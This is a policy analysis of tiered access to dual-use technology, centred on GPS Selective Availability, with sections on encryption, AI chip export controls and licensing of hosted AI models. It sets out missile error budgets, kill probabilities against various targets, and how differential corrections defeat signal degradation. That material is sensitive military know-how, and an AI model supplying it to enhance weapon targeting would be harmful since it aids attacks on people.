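# Tiered access to dual-use technologies: degrading, restricting or licensing capability by class of user

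## What tiered access is and how governments use it

In 1999, a civilian using the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite navigation system of the United States, got a position accurate to about 100 metres. A soldier with a military receiver got one several times more accurate from the same satellites. The difference arose because the US Defense Department deliberately added an error, known as Selective Availability (SA), to the satellites' signals, and only authorised receivers could remove it. The public tier was called the Standard Positioning Service (SPS) and the military tier the Precise Positioning Service (PPS).

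The size of the military's advantage in GPS accuracy depends on the measure. The *Standard Positioning Service Performance Specification* (1995) specified a horizontal error for civilians of no more than 100 metres, 95% of the time. The specified military figure was 16 metres, but the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that this is the radius of a sphere containing only half of all position fixes, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap. National Dong Hwa University's *Precise Positioning Service (PPS) and Standard Positioning Service (SPS)* gives comparable horizontal figures of 22 metres for military users and 100 metres for civilians, an advantage of between four and five times. Comparisons of weapon accuracy can mislead in the same way, because engineers usually state it as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around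 the true position that contains half of all fixes or impacts.

Tiered access is a policy under which a government allows different users different levels of one technology. The best-known case is GPS before May 2000. The technology is nearly always dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government could keep a purely military technology for its own forces, and it would have little reason to restrict a purely civilian one.

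A user class is a group of users subject to the same rules, and a tier is the level of capability that the class may have. Governments cannot observe what people intend to do, so they sort them by something they can check. For GPS, this was possession of a decryption key, which went to US and allied forces, certain US agencies and a few approved civilians. For AI chips, it is largely where a company and its parent are headquartered. These criteria are proxies for intent, so they will put some harmless people in the lower tier and some dangerous ones in the upper tier.

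### Three levers

A government can tier access to a technology by degrading, restricting or licensing it. Degrading means giving everyone the technology but deliberately making some users' version worse. Restricting means withholding a product or capability from some users altogether. Licensing means allowing supply or use only with official permission, usually with conditions.

| | Degrade | Restrict | License |
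|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | A working but worse version | Nothing | The product, on conditions |
| Who enforces it | The operator or manufacturer, by design | The supplier and customs, on government orders | A licensing agency, relying on the supplier's checks |
| How fast the government can reverse it | At once for a broadcast signal; slowly for weak products already sold | As fast as the supplier can resume service or shipping | Case by case; new terms do not recall goods already delivered |
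| How users usually evade it | They correct the error or remove the weakness | They buy elsewhere, use a middleman or rent access abroad | They misstate the end user, or divert the goods after delivery |

GPS users evaded the degraded signal with differential GPS (DGPS). The Naval Postgraduate School's *GPS Accuracy Levels* describes how a reference receiver at a known point measures the current error on each satellite's signal and broadcasts it, so that nearby receivers can subtract it. Renting is a newer way around restrictions, since a Chinese company that cannot import an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent the use of one in a data centre in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 against such remote use. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,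 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

A licensing requirement can in practice restrict access, even for users it does not cover. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

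### Why governments do it

Officials have given at least five reasons for limiting some users to a lower tier, often several at once. The reasons imply different tests of success, so a policy can pass one and fail another.

The most obvious purpose of tiered access is to deny enemies a capability. The U.S. Code allows export controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of U.S. security. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews efforts since the Cold War to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It finds that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them from acquiring dual-use capabilities, and that it spurred some of them to develop their own.

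Keeping a military lead is a more modest aim, and the same statute lists it separately. A rival may have the technology as long as one's own forces have something better. Governments have to keep updating the control thresholds, because a threshold that only the most advanced equipment met five years ago may now cover ordinary office equipment.

A third motive, which governments seldom state, is to preserve intelligence access. Strong encryption makes foreign messages harder to read, so a state that intercepts them has a reason to allow only weak encryption to be exported. In 1996 a presidential order exempted encryption from the usual review of whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The stated reason, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, was that disclosing the facts could reveal classified information, and this deliberate secrecy makes the policy hard for outsiders to judge.

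Buying time for defences has become a prominent rationale for tiered access to AI. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic judged a Mythos model too dangerous for public release and first gave it to the US government, major technology companies and a few dozen trusted security vendors. Mythos had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, and early access lets defenders look for such flaws before attackers have the same tool. This rationale fits best with what Gallagher and colleagues found because it requires only delay, though the delay helps only if defenders use it.

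Finally, governments can use the upper tier to reward allies. US law names military interoperability with NATO as a purpose of export controls, and allied forces had access to the full GPS signal. When the Commerce Department published a worldwide rule on AI chips and models in January 2025, Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of allies' wish to share in the technology's benefits, as quoted in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The industry complained that the rule would discourage the use of American technology abroad.

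That complaint has some basis in the statute, which permits controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. The statute also treats the ability of American firms to compete in world markets as a security interest, so lost sales are a security concern as well as an economic one.

### Export licences, deemed exports and foreign availability

Most of these policies run through export control law. In the United States the main agency for dual-use items is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and an export licence is its permission to send a given item to a given recipient. An exporter may need one for any of three reasons:

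- The item appears on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by technical parameters, and the destination is one for which that entry requires a licence.
- The item is not listed, but the buyer or the intended use is of concern. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives weapons of mass destruction, and military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo, as the standard triggers for these "catch-all" controls.
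- The bureau writes to one company, confidentially, and informs it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form.

A licence usually carries conditions. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists those for Nvidia's H200 AI chip. Among other things, the exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military users, describe to the bureau how the buyer vets its own customers, and name any intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

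Under the rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer at a laboratory in California reads controlled design documents, the law treats it as an export to France. The bureau's *Deemed exports* explains that US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The definition covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that the machine runs.

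Foreign availability is the degree to which a restricted user can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the restricting country's control. In US law, it is a yes-or-no finding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions: the item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For a rival power, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that all four conditions are met, the national security control ends, unless the President decides to keep it and pursues negotiations to end the foreign supply.

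As written, this procedure is a strong check on pointless controls, but it seems that nobody has used it for some time. The text in force in May 2026 still counted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the "controlled countries", though they have been NATO members since 2004. A designer should adopt the four criteria but not rely on the process.

### Hosted and open-weight AI models

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send it questions over the internet but don't receive the weights, so the provider can monitor use, change the model or withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and no one can recall the copies.

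Hosted models are therefore easier to control in practice, but not easier to fit into export law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays at home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question "releases" anything in the legal sense, since the user never sees the weights or the code. The bureau had long advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule on rented chips as a significant exception to that advice.

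US export rules generally do not cover software published without restriction, and a January 2025 control on the weights of the most advanced AI models exempted published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out. The government formally rescinded that control in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

Hosting is an imperfect barrier too, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a hosted model and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Hosting also makes the provider the gatekeeper, and Reddie notes that such firms have commercial incentives that may not match the public's.

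### The cases

| Dates | Technology | Lever | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1990 to May 2000 | GPS | Degrade | Civilian positions good to about 100 metres |
| 1990s, mostly lifted in 2000 | Encryption software | Degrade | Foreign buyers got keys short enough to break |
| From 1992 | Commercial satellite imagery | License | Operators sell only what their licences allow |
| From the mid-1990s | High-performance computers | License | Lower performance limits for riskier countries |
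| From October 2022 | AI chips | License | China and others need permission for the fastest chips |
| 2026 | AI models for security and biology | Degrade, with verified exceptions | The public version blocks more requests |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | License in form, restrict in effect | Foreign nationals lost access, and so did everyone else |

Tiered restrictions vary widely in how long they last. Selective Availability lasted ten years. The order on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. US regulations still refer to "Computer Tier 3" destinations, a category left over from the computer controls of the 1990s.

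### What a designer has to decide

Anyone designing or judging a tiered policy faces six questions. Their order matters, because a bad answer to the first makes the rest pointless.

1. Would the lower tier deny an adversary anything, given what other suppliers sell and what users can fix for themselves?
2. Which lever suits the technology: a worse signal, a weaker product, a performance limit by country, or a licence for the supplier?
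3. How will the gatekeeper tell user classes apart, and how many legitimate users will fail the check?
4. What happens to people who already depend on the technology if the restriction arrives overnight?
5. What event or date should end the policy, and who has the job of noticing?
6. For frontier AI, which answers from satellites, software and chips still hold when the product is a hosted model that its provider can change at any time, or a file that anyone can copy?

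## Deciding whether a lower tier denies an adversary anything

To judge whether a lower tier protects anyone, a designer first has to specify who would attack what, and with which weapon, and then compare the damage an adversary could do with the lower tier and with the upper one. "Denying the enemy accuracy" is too vague a goal for this comparison, because a navigation error of 100 metres may well save a bunker from a single missile but won't save a city.

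In 1995, two expert groups made this comparison for Selective Availability. A National Research Council committee did so at the request of Congress, and the research institute RAND did so for the White House in *The Global Positioning System: Assessing National Policies* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995). Both groups doubted that the degraded signal denied adversaries much, but the Defense Department thought it did.

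### Two measures of accuracy

The two sides often quoted different figures for the same signal because the military states most of its requirements as CEP, the radius that contains half of all fixes, while civilian documents use 2drms. This is twice the square root of the average squared distance between the fixes and the true position. According to the National Research Council, a circle with a radius of 2drms contains between 95.5% and 98.2% of fixes, depending on how elongated their scatter is. If the scatter is circular, 2drms is 2.4 times CEP, so a 2drms of 100 metres and a CEP of 42 metres describe the same accuracy.

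### The Defense Department's case

The US Department of Defense compared the accuracy of GPS for its own forces with that of the public signal. The circular error probable specified for US forces was 8 metres. For the public signal, it was 42 metres with Selective Availability on and would have been about 12.5 metres with it off. The National Research Council records the department's belief that Selective Availability gave US forces a distinct strategic and tactical advantage.

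The gap between 42 and 8 metres overstates what SA contributed, though. The military signal had its own encryption, which would have kept unauthorised users out with SA on or off. SA worsened an adversary's accuracy from 12.5 metres to 42, and a defender of the policy has to justify it by that difference.

Officials also expected adversaries to use the plain public signal rather than remove the added error with differential corrections, because the plain signal took less effort and skill. Some added that US forces could find a local correction station in wartime and destroy or jam it.

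### What the withheld accuracy was worth

Suppose that a missile must land within a distance R of its target to destroy it, and that navigation is the only source of error. If the errors follow a circular normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the chance of landing within R is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

In such a distribution, the chance of missing by more than R falls exponentially with the square of R and is, by the definition of CEP, one half when R equals CEP. The table applies this formula to the Defense Department's three levels, rounding 12.5 metres up to 13 as the committee sometimes did. The last column uses Pace and colleagues' figure for differential GPS, 5 metres 2drms, or a CEP of about 2 metres.

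| Required distance R | Public signal, SA on (42 m CEP) | Public signal, SA off (13 m) | Military signal (8 m) | Differential GPS (about 2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4% | 34% | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 m | 30% | 97.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 m | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 m | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

SA made a large difference to an attacker who had to land within 30 metres and had only the public signal. Assuming independent errors, the attacker would have needed seven missiles for a 90% chance of at least one hit with SA on, but only one with SA off. Pace and colleagues estimated that potential adversaries typically had between a few tens and a few hundred precision weapons. For an adversary with a hundred, SA could therefore have cut the number of targets it could attack with that chance of success from a hundred to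 about fourteen.

At 1,000 metres the tiers make no difference. By the same formula, SA lowered the chance of a hit by more than ten percentage points only where R was between about 5 and 77 metres. Below that range the public signal was too inaccurate even without SA, and above it the signal was accurate enough even with SA.

A lower tier therefore matters only where the adversary needs more than the lower tier provides, the higher tier would meet that need, and no substitute fills the gap. In the table, differential GPS fills it completely.

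The department's figures, if anything, understated how much accuracy SA withheld. They came from specifications, whereas the National Research Council noted recent measurements with SA off that were accurate to within 5 to 10 metres 95% of the time. A later official standard, listed in *GPS Performance*, specifies a global average of 9 metres or better, also 95% of the time. This corresponds to a CEP of about 4 metres and about a 97% chance of landing within 10 metres. Removing SA therefore gave the public more than was assumed in the 1995 argument, at least against small targets.

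### The National Research Council's reply

The committee disputed the department's case, arguing that the higher tier's extra capability was irrelevant to some harms and that an adversary could get it elsewhere to cause the others.

Attacks on cities were the clearest example of a use for which the extra accuracy didn't matter. The National Research Council argued that an accuracy of 100 metres was more than adequate for delivering chemical, biological or even explosive weapons if the aim was terror. It added that an enemy would probably not share the US military's interest in limiting collateral damage. American forces wanted precision partly to avoid hitting the wrong building, so an enemy indifferent to this would lose less from poor accuracy. A capability's value to one's own forces is therefore a bad guide to how much an adversary suffers without it.

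The committee accepted that better accuracy would help an enemy hit valuable point targets, such as a single building, but thought that substitutes had already made the policy ineffective against this threat. Commercial and government differential services offered accuracies approaching 1 metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world. US civilian agencies, including the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration, were building some of these services, which corrected an error that another part of the government had added.

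An adversary could also build its own station. The equipment was cheap and small, and a crew could install it in less than an hour. Broadcasting at low power or in very short bursts would make the station hard to find. The committee believed that any enemy sophisticated enough to operate GPS-guided weapons could do this too. A larger deliberate error would not have helped, because the corrections would have removed it as well.

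This seems to be the stronger side of the argument, although Pace and colleagues agreed with the department that a network of small stations would be difficult to hunt down. They judged electronic warfare against the stations relatively simple. The bigger obstacle was political. A US commander who was able to jam the stations might not have been allowed to, because they might stand in a neutral country or serve ships and aircraft whose safety depended on them. The study simulated 13 medium-frequency transmitters of the type that guides shipping in Northeast Asia, and found that they could cover large areas, especially at night, when such signals travel further.

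The other substitute was GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, which had no equivalent of SA. The committee judged it about as accurate as undegraded GPS, and Russia planned to complete the constellation in 1995. The case for GLONASS as a substitute was weaker than the case for differential GPS, because a substitute has to be obtainable and dependable as well as accurate. Pace and colleagues found no large market in GLONASS receivers and doubted that the system would become a true alternative while the United States kept GPS running well.

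The committee proposed jamming the public signal in the area of a conflict instead. Jamming would take away the basic position as well as the extra accuracy, and differential corrections are useless without a signal to correct. It would also spare civilians elsewhere, whereas SA degraded the signal worldwide at all times. But most military receivers had to pick up the public signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one, so US forces needed new equipment and training before they could jam freely.

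### What RAND found about missiles

The formula above treats navigation as the only source of error, but missiles miss for many other reasons. Pace and colleagues calculated how much these matter. For each ballistic missile, they drew up an error budget listing every source of error along and across the line of flight. They combined the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest errors dominate. They then recalculated the CEP, assuming that GPS corrected the navigation errors that build up while the engine burns.

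The Scud B, a Soviet missile that many developing countries owned, had an estimated circular error probable (CEP) of 730 metres at a range of 300 kilometres. Along the line of flight, imprecise engine cutoff contributed 400 metres of error, and wind, air density and other effects during re-entry contributed 440. GPS could fix neither. It could fix other errors, such as those of the gyroscopes, but these contributed only about 100 metres each in that direction. GPS therefore improved the missile's accuracy by about 20%, and Selective Availability (SA) made little difference. The accuracy of North Korea's No Dong 1 improved by about 25%, again with almost no effect from SA.

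| Missile | Range | CEP without GPS | With GPS, SA on | With GPS, SA off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B | 300 km | 730 m | About 580 m | Almost the same |
| No Dong 1 | 1,000 km | 1,850 m | About 1,390 m | Almost the same |
| Hypothetical advanced missile | 600 km | 600 m | 215 m | 160 m |

SA mattered more for the advanced missile, which the study assumed to have precise engine cutoff and a steadier re-entry. For this missile, a velocity error of 1 metre per second at cutoff shifts the point of impact by about 500 metres. A receiver could measure velocity to about 0.3 metres per second with SA on and 0.1 with it off, giving misses of 150 and 50 metres. Errors that GPS could not correct contributed another 150 metres. Combining the errors by the same square-root method gives about 212 and 158 metres, close to the study's results. So access to the degraded signal removed 385 metres of error,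 and switching SA off would have removed only 55 more.

Analysts still separate the sources of error in this way. *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems* (2025) does so for intercontinental missiles by simulating whole trajectories under randomly varied conditions.

Cruise missiles gained far more from GPS. Without it, they would rely mainly on inertial navigation, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement from the launch point and becomes less accurate as errors accumulate. Pace and colleagues estimated that the best inertial system a developing country could legally buy would become less accurate than degraded GPS after about two minutes. GPS errors do not accumulate during flight, so even the degraded public tier removed the main obstacle to long flights.

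The study then estimated the chance that one cruise missile carrying 125 kilograms of high explosive would destroy various targets:

- A wooden building was fairly safe from a missile that used the degraded signal. It was in serious danger with SA off or with differential corrections.
- A sturdy industrial installation was at high risk only from a missile with differential corrections.
- Ports, warehouses and airfields were vulnerable even to missiles using the degraded signal.
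- For nuclear, chemical and biological warheads, the degraded signal was in most cases more than accurate enough.

The first two results depend on the attacker knowing the target's position to within about 5 metres. With an error of 50 metres, neither building faced a high risk, whatever the signal quality. Many important point targets also move, which makes them very hard for a country with few reconnaissance assets to locate. In the study's detailed results, SA has a clear effect on small, soft targets, but the summary of the cruise missile findings describes that effect as minimal. The detailed results fit the formula above better.

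Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) concluded that an aggressor benefited most from the basic signal, not its most accurate form. Later events don't settle whether SA had been limiting the spread of cruise missiles. After SA ended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the defence analyst Christopher Bolkcom told a Senate hearing that GPS had probably done more than any other event to draw attention to that spread. But he was speaking of the arrival of GPS as a whole, and the same article gives efficient small engines as a second cause.

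### A test of four parts

The dispute over SA suggests four questions to ask about any proposed lower tier. A designer should ask them separately for each harm, because the answers for an attack on a bunker can be the opposite of those for an attack on a city.

1. Does the harm depend on the withheld margin? This calls for an estimate of the damage an adversary could do at each level, including whatever else limits the adversary. SA passed for small fixed targets in known positions. It failed for cities and large sites, and for missiles as crude as the Scud.
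2. Are substitutes scarce? The answer should cover what adversaries can build for themselves and what they can buy at home or abroad. The foreign availability rules in US export law are too narrow here, since they count only non-US sources and would miss a correction signal from the US Coast Guard. SA failed this part by 1995.
3. Does the supplier control a point of supply? There must be some place where the government, or a company under its orders, can actually withhold the margin. SA did well here in one respect, because the United States ran every GPS satellite. But it had no comparable control over correction stations.
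4. Can legitimate users do without the margin? Many could not. Car navigation, for instance, needed an accuracy of 5 to 20 metres. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported complaints from commercial users that the degraded signal forced them to spend billions of dollars a year on ways to improve it.

Some of those legitimate users were American soldiers. The Defense Department turned SA off during the Gulf War and again for the 1994 operation in Haiti because many troops carried civilian receivers. The National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration observed in a joint summary that the military had switched off the protection in the circumstances it was meant for.

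If the first or second part fails, the tier denies the adversary little or nothing. If the third fails, the government cannot enforce the policy. The fourth part concerns cost, but it also affects the second, because people who need the margin will pay for a way to get it back, and adversaries can then buy the same thing. Pace and colleagues thought SA might itself have pushed users towards differential services. If so, the policy helped to create the substitutes that defeated it, and its early results would have overstated how effective it could remain.

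Encrypting the military signal on the same satellites, a restriction known as anti-spoofing, does much better on the test. It also makes deceiving military receivers with a false signal much harder. Because the government controls the keys, adversaries have to use the public frequency, which US forces can jam while they continue to use their own. Differential corrections are no substitute for the encrypted signal, because they improve accuracy without protecting a receiver against jamming. The encryption disadvantages some civilian users, particularly in aviation and some scientific work, but most never needed the encrypted signal. The National Research Council committee that wanted an immediate end to SA recommended keeping this encryption.

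## Degrading a public signal: GPS Selective Availability

Users could undo Selective Availability (SA), but the encrypted military signal from the same GPS satellites was much harder to exploit. Surveyors without keys still got useful measurements from the encrypted signal. These outcomes follow from what the satellites broadcast and how receivers use it to calculate a position.

### How a receiver finds its position

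GPS satellites orbit at a height of about 20,200 kilometres, and a receiver measures how long their radio signals take to arrive. *NAVSTAR GPS User Equipment Introduction* (1996), a US military manual, describes the process, which has five main steps:

1. Each satellite continuously broadcasts a code, a fixed pattern of ones and zeros timed by an atomic clock on board. It also broadcasts a navigation message containing its orbit and a correction for its clock.
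2. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts the copy in time until it matches the incoming signal.
3. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time plus the error of the receiver's own clock. The receiver multiplies it by the speed of light to get a distance, called a pseudorange because it still contains the clock error.
4. From the navigation message, the receiver calculates where the satellite was when the signal left it.
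5. The receiver does the same for at least three more satellites, and solves for its position and its clock error together.

For each satellite *i*, the equation is:

ρᵢ = √((xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²) + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the pseudorange, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. There are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so the receiver needs four satellites. Because it solves for b, it can use a cheap quartz clock.

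The receiver cannot correct an error in a satellite's clock or orbit this way. It has to rely on the clock and orbit information it receives, and a clock error of only 3 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by about a metre. SA worked by making that information wrong.

Position errors are larger than range errors by a factor that depends on how the satellites are spread across the sky. For horizontal positions this factor, the horizontal dilution of precision, is typically about 2. A typical range error of 25 metres therefore gives a 2drms of 2 × 2 × 25, or 100 metres.

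### The public code and the military code

Each satellite broadcasts two codes, the public coarse/acquisition (C/A) code and the military precision (P) code. The P code is called the Y code when encrypted, and engineers write P(Y) for either form.

| | C/A code | P(Y) code |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.023 million bits a second | 10.23 million bits a second |
| Distance the signal travels during one bit | About 293 m | About 29 m |
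| Repeats | Every millisecond | Every week |
| Frequencies | L1 (1575.42 MHz) | L1 and L2 (1227.6 MHz) |
| Encryption | None | Normally on |

The faster P code allows finer measurement. If a receiver can align its copy of the code to within a given fraction of a bit, its error in metres is one-tenth as large with the P code as with the slower code.

Military receivers can also use the second frequency to correct for the delay that radio signals pick up in the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. The delay depends on the signal's frequency, so a military receiver can calculate it by comparing the arrival times on L1 and L2. A receiver with only the C/A code has to estimate the delay from a rough model in the navigation message.

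The short public code's advantage is that a receiver can search all of it quickly. A receiver needs a very precise time before it can find its place in a week-long code. Military receivers usually took the time from the navigation message of the public C/A signal, so they needed that signal at start-up.

### Why the Defense Department degraded the public code

According to the National Research Council, the designers of GPS expected the military code to be accurate to 10 metres and the C/A code to 100. They did not originally plan to degrade either signal. The C/A signal would have been less accurate simply because it used a slower code on one frequency.

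Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations* (Beser and Parkinson, 1981), a study for NASA, gave typical errors before smoothing of about 16 metres for the military P code and 32 metres for the public C/A code. The public signal was therefore about half as accurate as the military one, rather than a tenth as accurate.

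In the late 1970s, a Joint Chiefs of Staff report recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department first specified 500 metres for the public tier, then announced in June 1983 that the limit would be 100 metres. It switched on Selective Availability in March 1990, using a newer generation of satellites built to support it.

Beser and Parkinson also recorded why officials thought degradation suited navigation. Any outside access to some communications systems can do severe damage, so a government has to block it completely. But it can degrade a navigation signal to varying extents, which allows a compromise between civilian and military interests.

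Their forecast of the policy was wrong in two respects. They expected a guaranteed public accuracy of 60 to 100 metres CEP by about 1990, but it was better, at about 42 metres CEP. They also thought the department was unlikely to leave SA on continuously, but it was on nearly all the time for ten years.

The delay between the first tests and 1990 was a drawback, because some users had already had more accurate positioning when the lower tier arrived and knew what they had lost. According to Penn State, surveyors were using commercial GPS receivers in the early 1980s, and it soon became clear that civilian receivers were accurate to much better than 100 metres.

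### What SA did to the signal

SA falsified two terms in the equation above. One technique, called dither, varied the satellite's clock and so changed the pseudorange ρᵢ. The other, called epsilon, put false orbit data in the navigation message, so the receiver used the wrong satellite position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ).

The Defense and Transportation Departments agreed limits on how fast the error could change. The *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1995) includes them among its limits for each satellite:

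| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Range error | Never more than 150 m |
| Rate of change of the range error | Never more than 2 m per second |
| Acceleration of the range error | No more than 8 mm per second² for 95% of the time, and never more than 19 |

A stationary user saw the reported position wander at about a metre per second. It seldom stayed more than 100 metres from the true position for longer than a minute. Errors a few seconds apart were similar, but errors more than about four minutes apart were only weakly related. Users who could stay in one place, such as surveyors, could therefore reduce the error by averaging, but pilots could not. If readings four minutes apart were fully independent, averaging an hour of them would reduce the random error by a factor of nearly four.

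The table below is adapted from the National Research Council's budget of typical range errors. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the errors from each source.

| Source of range error | SA on | SA off |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 m | 0 |
| Ionosphere | 7.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Unintended clock and orbit errors | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Lower atmosphere, receiver noise and reflected signals | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
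| Total range error | 25.3 m | 8.1 m |
| Horizontal position error (2drms) | 101.2 m | 32.5 m |

An error of 24 metres corresponds to about 80 billionths of a second on the satellite's clock. This error was so much larger than the others that reducing the others made almost no difference to civilians. Eliminating the ionospheric error completely would have reduced the total range error with SA on only from 25.3 metres to 24.4.

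SA also made real faults harder to notice. A receiver with six or more satellites in view can compare their signals and identify one that has failed, but this is difficult when every range may be deliberately 25 metres out. An analysis by the MITRE Corporation for the Council estimated that, with 21 satellites working, aircraft could make this check during a non-precision approach (a landing approach without vertical guidance) 80.9% of the time with SA on and 91.1% with it off. Designers who degrade a product used for safety should expect that the added error may hide real faults.

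### How authorised receivers removed the error

The errors looked random, but a receiver with the right cryptographic keys could calculate and subtract them in a dedicated security module. According to the manual, a military receiver locks on to the C/A code, reads the navigation message, decodes the key information, removes SA and only then moves to the P(Y) code.

A military receiver without a valid key performed like a civilian one. This is useful for an upper tier, because someone who steals the equipment gains little once the keys expire. The disadvantage was that supplying keys to every legitimate user took work. In 1995 this was still done manually, and the National Academies called it laborious and time-consuming.

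The department could set the size of the error, but *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), an official US page, confirms that SA was global and could not be applied by region. Only the President, acting through the National Command Authority, could change the fixed peacetime level.

### How civilians removed the error

Civilians could measure the error directly, so they did not need the keys. A differential GPS (DGPS) station has a surveyed position, so it can calculate how far away each satellite should be. It subtracts that distance from the pseudorange it measures and broadcasts the difference as a correction.

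This works because nearby receivers share almost the same error. Dither is identical for everyone who receives a given satellite's signal at the same moment. The Defense Department's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* allowed an error of 100 metres in a single receiver's position, but only 1 metre in the relative position of two receivers that used the same satellites at the same time. The receivers had to be within about 40 kilometres of each other, and noise in some receiver models could raise the relative error to 6 metres.

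Epsilon is slightly harder to correct, because two receivers see the satellite from slightly different directions and a false orbit doesn't affect them equally. Beser and Parkinson derived an upper limit for the range error that remains after correction:

e ≤ S·d / r

Here S is the distance between the receiver and the station, d is the error in the satellite's position and r is the distance to the satellite, about 20,000 kilometres. With a station 100 kilometres away, an orbit error of 200 metres leaves an error of at most 1 metre, and an orbit error of 1 kilometre leaves at most 5 metres. Because the satellites are so far away, false orbit data gave little protection against corrections from a station in the same region.

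Engineers had tested differential GPS (DGPS) long before SA began. In January 1980, Texas Instruments flew a helicopter around a course with legs of about 10 kilometres at the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Without corrections, the errors were around 20 metres horizontally and 40 vertically. When the crew switched to differential mode, the errors fell at once to about 5 metres. They had come from out-of-date orbit data, so the test did not show that DGPS could keep up with a rapidly changing clock. But Beser and Parkinson calculated that a corrected C/A receiver would be equally accurate whether SA was on or off, with a horizontal error of about 16 metres, or 5 after smoothing.

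### How often the corrections had to arrive

Dither limited how long a correction stayed valid. The National Research Council calculated the longest interval between corrections that would keep clock error from adding more than 0.2 metres to a range.

The calculation assumes that the station also broadcasts how fast the error is changing. The receiver can then project the error forward, and only its acceleration makes the projection go wrong. With SA on, the typical acceleration was 0.004 metres per second². The remaining error grows as half the acceleration times the square of the time:

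0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t², so t = 10 seconds

With SA off, the only clock error left is the natural drift of the satellite's atomic clock, about 5 parts in 10 trillion. As the National Research Council shows, the range error then grows as the speed of light times this drift times the time:

0.2 = 300,000,000 × 0.0000000000005 × t, so t = 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes

SA therefore made DGPS operators send corrections about 130 times as often. The table applies the same two formulas to less demanding users.

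| Range error allowed | Interval with SA on | Interval with SA off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 10 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 1 m | 22 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| 5 m | 50 seconds | 9.3 hours |

The longer intervals in the last column are theoretical, because changes in the ionosphere and the satellites' orbits would require an update sooner. The column for SA on matters more to a policy designer. An ordinary radio link can easily send a few numbers every 10 seconds, and an adversary who could accept a range error of 5 metres could have waited nearly a minute between updates. The corrections in the Yuma test, which arrived every 30 seconds, would have left a typical range error of about 1.8 metres under SA.

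Faster dither would not have solved the problem. The time allowed between corrections shrinks only with the square root of the acceleration, so even at the maximum permitted acceleration of 19 millimetres per second², a correction every 4.6 seconds would have met the 0.2-metre target. To make a correction necessary every second, the department would have needed an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second², 21 times the maximum. That would have broken its agreement with the Transportation Department, and a station could still have sent corrections that often.

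### Surveying and aviation

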